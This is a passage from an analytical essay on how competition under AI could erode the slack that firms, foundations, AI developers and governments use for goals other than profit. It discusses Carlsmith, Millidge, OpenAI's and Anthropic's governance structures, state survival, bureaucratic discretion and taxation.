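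The closest example in business is an owner who wants only for her firm to be bigger next year. If she earns 10 percent a year and reinvests everything, her capital doubles in a little over seven years. Few real owners care only about size, but investors can reward a firm for acting as if its owners did.

Carlsmith listed several other advantages that a rival might have. The examples from the furniture trade are not his.

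| A rival may have an advantage if it | For example, in the furniture trade |
|---|---|
| is willing to lie, cheat or steal | It sells stained pine as oak |
| uses methods that others find wrong in themselves | It buys timber cut by forced labor |
| has nobody vulnerable to protect | It employs no elderly joiners who work slowly |
| doesn't mind what its successors want | It opens branches without checking that their managers share its aims |
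| holds values that are easier to spread | "Cheap chairs" wins people over faster than "well-trained joiners" |
| doesn't stop to think | It uses a new varnish before anyone has tested the fumes |

Some of these advantages would disappear if a court, a customer or a journalist found out about the behavior, but others would not. For example, a firm that employs no slow workers is doing nothing illegal, and its customers will probably never know.

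Carlsmith admitted that the Locust example favors the rival, since he could choose it from among all possible value systems. It would be surprising if no possible rival had any advantage. A real market, however, contains only the rivals that someone has founded and funded. Which competitor wins depends on the setting. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but not on land, and a workshop that loses on price may win on repairs. How much damage Locusts could do also depends on whether those who already hold resources can defend them easily. One commenter put the odds that holders could do so in space at about 80 percent. Similarly, a firm with loyal customers can keep its market against a faster-growing rival without spending much.

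If some values have a lasting disadvantage, people can protect them only by limiting competition, for instance by banning the creation of agents with Locust-like goals. Carlsmith found such limits frightening. He compared them to Cronus eating his children so that none could overthrow him, and warned that they can bring tyranny, stagnation and the vices of guilds and monopolies. He still thought the best futures would need some limits. He was more hopeful about ending arms races and similar waste, because everyone involved has a reason to stop.

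### What competition has produced

Carlsmith's worry rests on a general suspicion that if power and goodness are different things, and competition selects for power, the two will eventually diverge. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, is more optimistic in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the text of a December 2025 talk. The talk began with plankton, which face extremely harsh competition in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. Yet no single best plankton has displaced the rest. Energy that a species spends on one ability is not available for another, so species specialize. When one species spreads, others gain by specializing against it, which reduces its numbers.

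Millidge thinks that competition also produced human values. People who formed groups defeated people who fought alone, so affection and friendship helped people survive. Curiosity led them to explore, and anger and envy to punish those who broke agreements or became too powerful. Duty, honor and later liberalism helped larger societies cooperate, and in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries liberal societies outcompeted most others. In his view, slack mostly produces drift, because a species under little pressure changes at random and most random changes are for the worse.

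That describes genes better than managers, because mutations are random, while somebody at each hospital decided to treat uninsured patients. Some slack in firms does resemble drift, such as a machine that stands idle because nobody updated the schedule. But other slack paid for free care and political reporting, and competition removed some of both. Millidge may be right about how human kindness began but wrong about what happens to a particular act of kindness when prices fall.

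He also said that competition produces cooperative values only under certain conditions, and that AI might not meet all of them.

| Condition for cooperative values | How AI might change it |
|---|---|
| Agents have roughly equal power | One agent may become far stronger than any other, though perhaps not stronger than all the others together |
| Both sides can gain from dealing with each other | An AI system with a single goal has less to trade than a person who wants many things |
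| Cheating is possible, so agents need ways to prevent it | AI systems may be able to read one another's internal states, which would leave the values that guard against cheating without a purpose |
| Agents remember how others have behaved | AI systems may remember far better than people |
| Agents can communicate well | AI systems may exchange internal states directly, without using words |
| Agents can't calculate everything, so they rely on rules such as "do not steal" | A powerful enough system could work out each time whether stealing pays |

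Better memory and communication would make cooperation easier, and Millidge thinks AI systems might cooperate much more than people do. But cooperation can come at other people's expense, as when pricing programs keep prices high. The terms of cooperation depend on who takes part. Workshops that share a timber yard for twenty years will probably treat one another fairly because each can hurt the others, but that gives them no reason to be fair to an apprentice, who can't hurt any of them.

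Several commenters made a similar objection. One said that companies also have reputations and keep agreements, which is useful, but a world containing only companies would be dead. Another asked how people, who cooperate so well with their equals, have treated other species. Millidge accepted that cooperation among AI systems might not include humans.

The most detailed reply distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from being friendly only because it helps with something else. Someone who is friendly only for that reason will stop when it no longer helps, just as he would replace a calendar he had used for years with a better one. The commenter thought such habits very fragile, because even people of modest intelligence revise thousands of them as circumstances change.

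Firms have the same problem with goals that survive competition because they are profitable. An owner who trains apprentices because skilled workers are scarce will stop when software makes them plentiful. An owner who cares about the craft will want to continue but may not be able to afford it. A profitable training program can therefore survive competition for a long time even if nobody is left at the firm who would defend it once it started to lose money.

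The same commenter concluded that no natural force, including slack and competition, systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed, and claimed only that competition can produce good things and did so in human evolution. If that is right, we can't predict which goals will survive from the total amount of slack and the strength of competition alone. We would also need to know who has the slack, what they want to do with it, and what the competition rewards.

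### Competition between groups that shelter their members

Scott Alexander argued in *Studies On Slack* (2020) that competition can also favor groups that give their members slack. He imagined a planet of blind animals that need three separate mutations to grow an eye. Each mutation makes an animal need 1 percent more food, and none is useful without the other two. Under perfect competition, the first animal with one mutation loses to its neighbors, and eyes never develop. If competition is weaker, an animal with one or two mutations may live long enough to have a descendant with all three, which then outcompetes everything else. With no competition, eyes might appear by chance but would not spread. Eyes are therefore most likely to evolve and spread under moderate competition.

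No single animal can decide to compete less, because its neighbors would displace it. Alexander thought that groups can solve this problem if they have rules that bind their members and if groups with better rules do better. In the human body, for example, a cell that divides as fast as it can will beat its neighbors and eventually kill the body, so bodies have evolved ways to destroy such cells. Foxes have no shared rules, so they breed until they run out of rabbits and then starve.

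In Alexander's main human example, a researcher can publish five fashionable papers a year that nobody will remember, or start a three-part project that might end in a great discovery. If she chooses the project and her university reviews her every year, she will be only halfway through the first part at her first review, and she will lose her job to a colleague who published the five papers. But universities compete to be famous for great discoveries. If giving proven researchers tenure leads to better work, universities that offer it should pull ahead and others should copy them. Some funders also now award research grants by lottery, and the practice should spread if it produces better research.

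Alexander did not claim that this will always happen. Institutions resist change, and he assumed that politics and other obstacles keep universities from finding the ideal rules. He also gave the retailer Sears as an example of too much internal competition. Eddie Lampert reorganized the company into departments that traded with one another as if they were separate firms, so the product department had to pay the marketing department for its help. Alexander called this one of the main causes of the company's collapse. If he is right, a firm that makes its AI teams compete for resources, as Patel imagines, might lose to one that shelters some of them.

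But competition between groups protects only slack that eventually benefits the group. A university gets credit for a tenured professor's discovery. A workshop that trains apprentices gets much less, since many leave for competitors, and a hospital gets nothing from treating a patient who can't pay. The group also has to last long enough to benefit. If investors judge a workshop every quarter, a three-year project will look like a loss for eleven quarters.

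AI might speed up this process, because a firm that could copy itself could try several sets of rules at once and keep the best. It would find out sooner whether sheltering its researchers is profitable, but also that sheltering its apprentices isn't.

Even well-chosen shelter works only if the people it protects want to use it well. One of Alexander's readers described a researcher who cares only about himself. Without slack, he turns out fashionable papers to keep his job, and with secure tenure he plays video games. With moderate slack, he writes just enough papers to stay employed and plays games the rest of the time. Only a researcher who already wants to do good science will use the slack for it. The reader thought monopolists would also differ in how they used their slack, with some funding a laboratory and others buying a yacht.

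## Protection by ownership and charter

An owner who cares about a goal other than profit can pay for it by accepting a lower return. Such owner forbearance doesn't depend on inefficiency. When AI brought the three furniture makers to the same cost per chair, the price fell to 58 and the break-even firm had no slack. If its owner gives up 3 per chair, the firm can still spend 3 on apprentices, just as it could when chairs sold for 100. Inefficiency would leave less for them. If a chair cost the firm 60 to make, 2 of the 3 would go to keeping the firm open and only 1 to apprentices. An owner with a cause therefore has good reason to buy the same software as her rivals.

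Owners have something to give even in the most competitive industry, because prices must include a normal return on capital to last. Suppose a chair workshop has capital of $500,000 and earns the 5 percent that investors require, or $25,000 a year. Its managers have no discretion, but its owner can spend her $25,000 on a joinery school without making her chairs cost more to produce than anyone else's. She loses the growth that reinvesting the money would bring.

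She will also die one day, and her heirs may prefer the yacht.

### Companies that belong to foundations

Some founders have dealt with this by giving the company to a foundation, a legal body with a purpose and a board but no owners. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science and left it his brewery when he died in 1887. Northern Europe has many foundation-owned companies, and a few are very large.

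| Company | Foundation's share of the capital | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsberg (beer) | about 30% | The foundation, with about three-quarters |
| Novo Nordisk (medicines) | about 28% | The foundation, with about three-quarters |
| Bosch (engineering) | about 94% | A separate trust, with about 93% |

The Danish foundations control so many votes because some of their shares carry ten times as many votes as ordinary ones. A foundation that held a quarter of the capital, all in ten-vote shares, would cast 77 percent of the votes if every other share carried one. At Bosch, the charitable foundation owns nearly all of the company but has no vote. The trust that votes is made up mostly of current and former Bosch executives and outside business leaders, and it has almost no claim on the profit.

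Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied foundation-owned companies for decades. Supporters of the model often repeat his research group's figure that about 60 percent of these companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10 percent of others. That is equivalent to an annual risk of disappearing of about 1.3 percent, compared with 5.6 percent. But part of the gap must come from selection, because founders rarely leave a foundation a company that is about to fail.

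Thomsen and Caspar Rose found in 2004 that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than other listed companies. Later Danish research found that they borrow less, replace their managers less often, pay somewhat better and keep their employees longer. If the foundations were giving up a lot of return for these practices, the companies should have looked less profitable. Either the foundations give up little, or patient ownership earns back roughly what it costs. Both explanations are encouraging for the companies' survival, but the first would mean that these owners protect only goals that cost fairly little.

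Foundations also protect what their charters name, which may not include jobs. In September 2025, after losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, Novo Nordisk announced that it would cut about 9,000 of its 78,400 jobs. Bosch, which is also mostly owned by a foundation, announced about 13,000 job cuts the same month. In October, Novo Nordisk's chairman and several directors said they would leave after a dispute with the foundation that controls the company, and the foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over the company's board. The foundation awards around 10 billion kroner a year in grants, mostly for science and health, and the money comes largely from its holding in the company. An owner that depends on a company for its income can be as impatient as any fund manager.

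Growth puts a different strain on these owners. Carlsberg's foundation long had to keep more than half of the brewer's capital, which limited how many shares the brewer could sell. A 2007 charter change let the foundation hold as little as a quarter, as long as it kept a majority of the votes. The next year Carlsberg raised about 30 billion kroner from shareholders to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation kept control by accepting a smaller share of the profit, which it uses to fund science.

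### Charters and special votes

A benefit corporation is a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, has allowed them since 2013. A benefit corporation's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the stated purpose.

The law lets directors decide how to balance profit against the other goals in the charter, and only shareholders can sue over that decision. To sue, they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. If a furniture maker's charter included training apprentices as a goal and the company then closed its school, the apprentices could not sue. The charter mainly protects managers who want to keep the school open from shareholders who say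 they have no right to do so.

Writing social goals into a company's charter doesn't protect its managers' jobs. In June 2020, shareholders of the French food company Danone voted by more than 99 percent to add social and environmental goals to its articles of association. Nine months later, after activist funds had complained about the company's results, the board removed the chief executive who had championed the change, Emmanuel Faber, but the goals remain in the articles.

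Special voting shares protect those in charge. While newspapers that had relied on classified ads were cutting their political editors, the New York Times was controlled by a family whose shares elect about two-thirds of the directors. The company borrowed $250 million from the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim at about 14 percent interest and cut about 100 newsroom jobs. It also suspended dividends from 2009 until 2013, and the family went without them for more than four years to help fund a newsroom that remained one of the largest in the country.

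Dual-class shares have become common. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. This is weak evidence that founder control improves results, since the founders who can demand it tend to run the companies that investors most want to buy.

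It is better evidence that investors will accept shares without votes, which leaves founders considerable freedom to follow their own preferences. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta through shares with extra votes, has kept funding its virtual-reality division despite losses of more than $70 billion.

### OpenAI's foundation

The two best-known AI developers have tried to combine these devices while raising more money than almost any earlier company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it added a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their investment, and any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

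In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it needed far more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional shares. It proposed that the nonprofit own stock but no longer run the business. SoftBank, which had agreed to invest up to $40 billion, could cut that sum sharply if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

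In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation and the caps on investors' returns ended. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the company's directors have agreed to consider only the mission on matters of safety and security.

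Outside investors gained the profit above the caps, while the foundation kept the power to say no. How far it will use that power depends on its directors, nearly all of whom also sat on the company's board when the new structure began. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen found that Danish foundation-owned companies do better financially when the foundation's board keeps some distance from the company's management. A board that has to stop its own company's product would seem to need that distance at least as much.

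### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. It sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its registration document for the sale, *Form S-1* (2026), describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% | None |
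| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The Trust has up to five members, none with a financial stake in the company. One seat was empty at the time of the filing. The others belonged to a health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The trustees have no say over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they influence the company mainly through the directors they choose.

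Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He considers the Trust a good governance body but not a specialist in AI safety. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more harshly that the Trust and board are weak and that fundraising and competition drive the company's decisions.

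The special share held by Anthropic's seven founders lapses only when fewer than three of them have remained at the company for 90 days, and new stock can't dilute it. Under this arrangement, the founders also lose little money when the company gives up profit for its mission. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies that each founder owns roughly 1.4 percent. Each therefore loses about 1.4 cents for every dollar of profit the company gives up, and would lose about 0.3 cents after giving away the 80 percent of their stock that they have pledged.

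Cheng and colleagues found that managers spend more on good causes when others bear the cost. Here that tendency helps the mission as long as the founders care about it, but it would equally help anything else they cared about.

### Who pays for the mission

In the accounts, public shareholders bear most of the cost of a company's mission, but today's shareholders may not have given anything up. Suppose a company could pay $10 a share every year but spends $1 of it on a mission. Investors who want a 5 percent return would pay $200 for the share without the mission and $180 with it. Someone who buys at $180 still earns 5 percent, so the loss fell on whoever held the shares when the market learned about the mission.

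The company still has to sell more shares each time it raises money. To raise $18 million it sells 100,000 shares instead of 90,000, which leaves the earlier owners with a smaller part of the company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raises the possibility that some investors would discount Anthropic's stock because it is a benefit corporation. New investors lose only if the mission costs more than they expected, so a company that wants to spare them has a reason to be open about the mission.

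Anthropic told buyers of its ordinary shares plainly that, in votes, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". It was less definite about how it would weigh their financial returns against its mission. It described a duty to balance shareholders' interests with the mission, which is weaker than a duty to put the mission first. Mowshowitz thinks the IPO document downplays the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. Anthropic also told investors that its success depends on having the best models, and that the models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

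Investors accepted these arrangements. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and another $26.0 billion from selling nonvoting shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

Contracts constrain a company more than shareholders without votes do, because those shareholders can only sell, while a supplier can demand its money on a fixed date. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. He counts $131 billion on hand before the offering, so with the new money Anthropic had about $249 billion before fees, or 31 percent of those commitments. The rest has to come from customers or further fundraising. Mills adds that some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. A company that has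 committed its future revenue therefore has less room for its mission than its share structure suggests.

### Commitments under competition

Both companies have loosened safety commitments and cited rivals as a reason. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets what it must do before releasing a dangerous model. The company wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

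Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause regardless of what others did. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time magazine that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. Founder control did not prevent the change because the founders themselves had come to think the promise too burdensome or pointless.

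The same company has also accepted costs for a goal other than profit. It refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled it a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. However, a reputation for refusing may also win it some customers and staff.

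Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on that second effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. To the extent that this works, the practice pays for itself, and no one has to give up profit to keep it. He gives no figures, and he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

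In the same essay, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment (how reliably it acts as people intend). He called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work.

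Mowshowitz had concluded a month earlier, from the registration document, that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay shows that it will slow down on its own for a few weeks. The company's shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). If investors were rewarding the delay, it was not a sacrifice. But they may have been reacting to rumors of a breakthrough against encryption, which had spread that weekend (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Either way, shareholders could not have voted the delay down.

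Protection therefore depends on who controls the company and what they want, and a charter does little to constrain them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that Anthropic's 2021 charter gave its purpose as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which the company later changed to humanity's long-term benefit. Either wording would allow both a six-week delay and racing ahead so that a less careful company doesn't get there first.

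Even controllers who want to hold back do so less when they act alone. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic, acting alone, is trying a wait of 14 days. The longer wait would need a rule that binds every rival, which is the other deliberate shelter.

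## States, administrative friction and room for political choice

A rule that binds every rival usually comes from a government, which can make one only if it has some freedom to choose. Governments also compete with one another for territory, investors and taxpayers, and a ruler can lose power through an election or a coup, much as a manager can lose her job in a takeover. A state's slack is whatever money or freedom its government has beyond what it needs to hold off other states and keep its domestic backers' support.

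Friction affects states' room for political choice in three ways. Competition rarely eliminates a state, officials don't carry out orders exactly, and no government can see everything it would like to tax.

### How rarely states die

In a 1979 book, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states to firms in a market. As John Mearsheimer explains in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), Waltz did not assume that governments act rationally. He relied on selection, as Alchian did for firms, in which states that adopt successful practices tend to rise and the others "fall by the wayside".

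This disciplines governments only if states actually fall. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, one state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently. The world then had about a third as many states as it has now, or roughly 65, so a state's average yearly risk of dying was about half a percent. Foundation-owned companies face more than twice that yearly risk, even by their supporters' figures.

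Bad government did not reliably lead to conquest either. An earlier statistical study, *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004), found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival, and found that location mattered more. States caught between two rivals were much more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would take the country first. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795, and a better-run treasury would not have changed Poland's location. About half of the states that died violently later came back, which bankrupt firms seldom do.

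After 1945 violent state death almost ceased, so governments had little reason to fear losing their states. Fazal credits a norm against conquest, helped by nuclear weapons and by trade, which let countries obtain resources without seizing them. Lemke, in *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), is more doubtful about the norm. When he looked only at the developing world, violent deaths declined among groups that hold territory without foreign recognition, such as Somaliland, but not among the recognized states that the norm is supposed to protect. Governments could still lose territory, as attempts to seize part of a country remained far more common than scholars had thought, according to *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020).

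Rulers used this safety very differently. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire did not need a strong army to defend his borders, and Fazal cites this as one reason he could concentrate on enriching himself. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and then spent heavily on schools and health care. Weak selection sheltered both governments, so it can't explain why only one of them neglected its people.

Governments' room for political choice may be shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI. *Conquests Are Back* (Fazal, 2025) argues that the norm against territorial conquest has been crumbling since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If this is right, governments will have to spend more on defense and will have less left for other goals, even if their offices become more efficient.

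### Officials who make policy at the counter

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) described police officers, teachers and welfare workers as policymakers. They have more clients than they can serve and rules too general to settle every case, so they decide who gets extra time, a warning or the benefit of the doubt, and those decisions are the policy that citizens experience. This discretion is agency slack in the public sector. The caseworkers at the job-training center used it to help the applicants least likely to find work, but Lipsky also described officials who favor the clients most likely to succeed, because success makes the office look good.

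Discretion can also shelter prejudice. Ariel White, Noah Nathan and Julie Faller emailed more than 7,000 local election officials in 48 American states with questions about voting. The officials answered less often when the sender had a Latino name.

Patronage depends on similar freedom higher up. Guo Xu studied the governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966. While the minister in London could choose governors freely, those with personal ties to him were more likely to get the better-paid colonies. In office, they granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. The differences in both pay and performance disappeared after the government abolished patronage appointments.

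Closer control doesn't always save money, though. In an experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues gave some officers more freedom from the monitors who approved their purchases. These officers paid 9 percent less without buying worse goods. The gain was larger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year, so the monitoring caused much of the waste. An AI system that checked purchases instantly might avoid the delay, in which case a government could tighten control without paying higher prices.

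Automation can also move discretion to someone else. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this in 2002 with the examples of Dutch student grants and traffic fines. Clerks once judged each grant application. When computers took over the routine decisions, the people who designed the system and translated the law into its rules made the important choices.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran until 2019, is an example of what can follow. To find people who had received too much in benefits, it took their annual income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year. If a man earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months and then lost his job, the scheme would treat him as if he had earned 1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when he had no income and rightly claimed benefits. Staff had previously pursued about 20,000 possible overpayments a year, and automation raised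 that to about 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully demanded at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people.

Officials who had to check each case had limited the damage that a bad rule could do. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, and a modern AI system might have noticed its mistake, but a faster system would have removed that limit however capable it was.

Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about governments in general. They expect AI officials to appeal to rulers because such officials would not take bribes, build up their own power or object to orders. A government that replaced its police with AI would get rid of officers who take bribes, but also those who would refuse to fire on a crowd.

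### What a government can see and tax

Citizens who can hide income keep control of money that the government would otherwise collect in tax. In Denmark, Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the tax authority on an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers, half of whom it audited thoroughly. People evaded tax on about 0.3 percent of the income that an employer or bank had reported to the authorities, such as wages, but on about 42 percent of the income that only they reported, such as a plumber's cash earnings.

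Suppose that people in a country earn 100, hide 10 and pay 40 percent tax on the rest, so the government collects 36. If software that compares receipts, bank records and building permits finds half of the hidden income, the government collects 38 without raising the tax rate or passing a law. When a foreman loses an unrecorded hour to the firm's owner, both belong to the same organization, but here the extra 2 moves from private citizens to the state, which can spend it on hospitals or surveillance.

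Being invisible to the state has often meant neglect as well. In 2020 the government of Togo wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest people but had no good record of who they were, so it used machine learning on satellite images and mobile phone data to choose them. Emily Aiken and colleagues estimated that this wrongly left out 4 to 21 percent fewer people than the geographic methods the government had considered. Identifying the poorest people accurately had been too expensive, and machine learning made it cheaper.

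AI may also shrink labor income, which governments find easiest to tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), whose paper *Position* argues for research on taxing AI use, note that taxes on labor are governments' largest source of revenue. If AI takes over much of the work, labor income becomes profit, which multinational companies can shift to low-tax countries by moving the ownership of software and other intangible assets there.

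They reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of GDP that taxes on labor can raise:

(1 − a) / (1 + e(1 − a))

Here a is the share of national income that goes to capital, and e measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If e is 0.5 and capital's share rises from 40 to 80 percent, the maximum falls from about 46 percent of GDP to about 18 percent.

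Governments could instead tax AI services. Irwin and colleagues favor a "token tax," which a provider would pay in the country where customers use its service, regardless of where it keeps its profits. At a rate of 10 percent, a service that costs a consumer $1 would bring in 10 cents. Without such a tax, a country that uses a lot of AI but has no large AI companies could lose much of its wage tax revenue and get little in return. Its government would then have less room to pursue any of its goals, while the country where the AI companies pay their taxes might have more.

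### Open economies and the welfare state

Something similar has already happened to governments on a smaller scale. From the 1980s onward, trade grew and capital could leave countries more easily, so states faced more competition. If competition eliminates unprofitable goals, the welfare state should have been among the first to go.

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn gave a reason to expect this in a 1997 paper on competition between governments. He argued that governments had mostly taken on tasks at which private markets had failed. Making governments compete would reintroduce the market, which would fail at those tasks again.

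Insurance against a life of low earnings is the clearest case. Suppose that half of a country's young people will earn 100 and the other half 40, and nobody knows who will be lucky. They might all vote to tax each lucky person 20 and give 20 to each unlucky one. But once people know their earnings, the lucky can move to a neighboring country without the tax, where they keep 100 instead of 80, and unlucky people from that country have a reason to move in. Soon the first country has many people to support and few to tax. A private insurer would fail in the same way if customers could leave once they learned they would never need to claim.

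Dani Rodrik's *Why Do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?* (1998) seems to contradict this. It compares government consumption as a share of GDP in more than 100 countries at the start of the 1990s with each country's imports and exports over the previous decade. Countries that traded more had larger governments, even after allowing for income, urbanization, the share of dependents in the population and other differences. This was true among both rich and poor countries. In Austria and the Netherlands, which trade a great deal, governments spent about half of GDP in the mid-1990s, compared with little more than a third in the United States and Japan.

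Rodrik's explanation was insurance again. A country that exports much of what it makes suffers when world prices move against it, and its voters want protection, which a larger government provides through steady jobs and benefits. He found that the link between trade and government size was strongest in countries whose export and import prices swung most. David Cameron had reported a similar pattern in 1978 for 18 rich countries, where openness to trade in 1960 predicted well how much the public sector grew over the next fifteen years.

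Later researchers questioned whether trade was the cause. Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg pointed out in 1998 that small countries trade more and also have larger governments relative to their economies, because a parliament or a foreign ministry costs a small country almost as much as a large one. Rati Ram tested this in 2009 with data on 154 countries between 1960 and 2000. When he followed the same countries over time, government size still rose with openness to trade, and differences in country size did not explain the increase.

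Evidence from within countries supports part of Rodrik's account. Stefanie Walter found in Swiss survey data that people hurt by globalization felt less secure and wanted more social protection. In the United States, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared areas that faced more and less competition from Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. Government payments for unemployment, disability and health care rose more in the more exposed areas, but by far less than household incomes fell.

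Rodrik and Sinn were partly writing about different things. Sinn's argument depends on people and capital being able to leave a country, but Rodrik measured trade in goods, which can grow without any taxpayers leaving.

Sinn's prediction holds up better where taxpayers can leave. The world's average headline corporate tax rate fell from about 40 percent in 1980 to about 24 percent in the early 2020s. Peter Egger, Sergey Nigai and Nora Strecker found that between 1994 and 2007, globalization in rich countries lowered the tax burden on the top 1 percent of workers and raised it on the middle class. Governments kept funding the welfare state by taxing people who were less likely to move, so competition limited whom they could tax more than what they could spend on.

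This precedent is only moderately reassuring about AI. The welfare states that survived depended on taxing workers, who stay put and whose employers report their wages. If AI moves income from those workers to mobile companies, governments lose the source of revenue that let them withstand the last round of competition. They can respond together, as in 2021, when more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent on the profits of large multinationals. But in 2025 the other members of the G7 agreed to exempt American companies from its main provisions.

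### Rivals who push others through the door

An old argument against the idea that technology dictates how people live is that a new device opens a door, but nobody has to walk through it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". A group can hold out until it runs short of resources or has to defend itself.

His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. They gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, which protected the position of the samurai. Historians dispute how far Japan gave up guns, since villagers kept many for hunting. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would come back with more ships. Within 23 years a new government had abolished the samurai's stipends and their right to wear swords.

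Japan had slack because the sea protected it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggested that a country on the Asian steppe could not have ignored foreign weapons for as long as Japan did, and Dafoe agreed that Japan's choice lasted only until the West decided to end it. Competition destroyed some things that people valued, but it also had benefits. The new government ordered schooling for all children because it needed educated workers and soldiers to catch up.

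*Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states. Leaders who fear attack or coercion by rival states are more willing to push reforms through. This suggests that AI will put more pressure on governments if several states are close together at the frontier than if one has a commanding lead.

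Perry World House's *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition* applies the idea to public offices and argues that the states that best transform their bureaucracies with AI will gain power. This is plausible for an air force or a customs service, but it's harder to see how a country would become vulnerable by letting its caseworkers spend longer with difficult applicants. Dafoe concedes that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, although he thinks warnings about falling behind a rival still influence domestic politics. The more likely danger for the caseworkers is that a finance minister will use such a warning to justify a cut she already wanted.

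### Rulers who need their citizens less

Foreign rivals limit what rulers can do, but most rulers since 1945 have had more to fear from their own citizens, soldiers and party colleagues. Kulveit et al. argue that AI would weaken this domestic limit.

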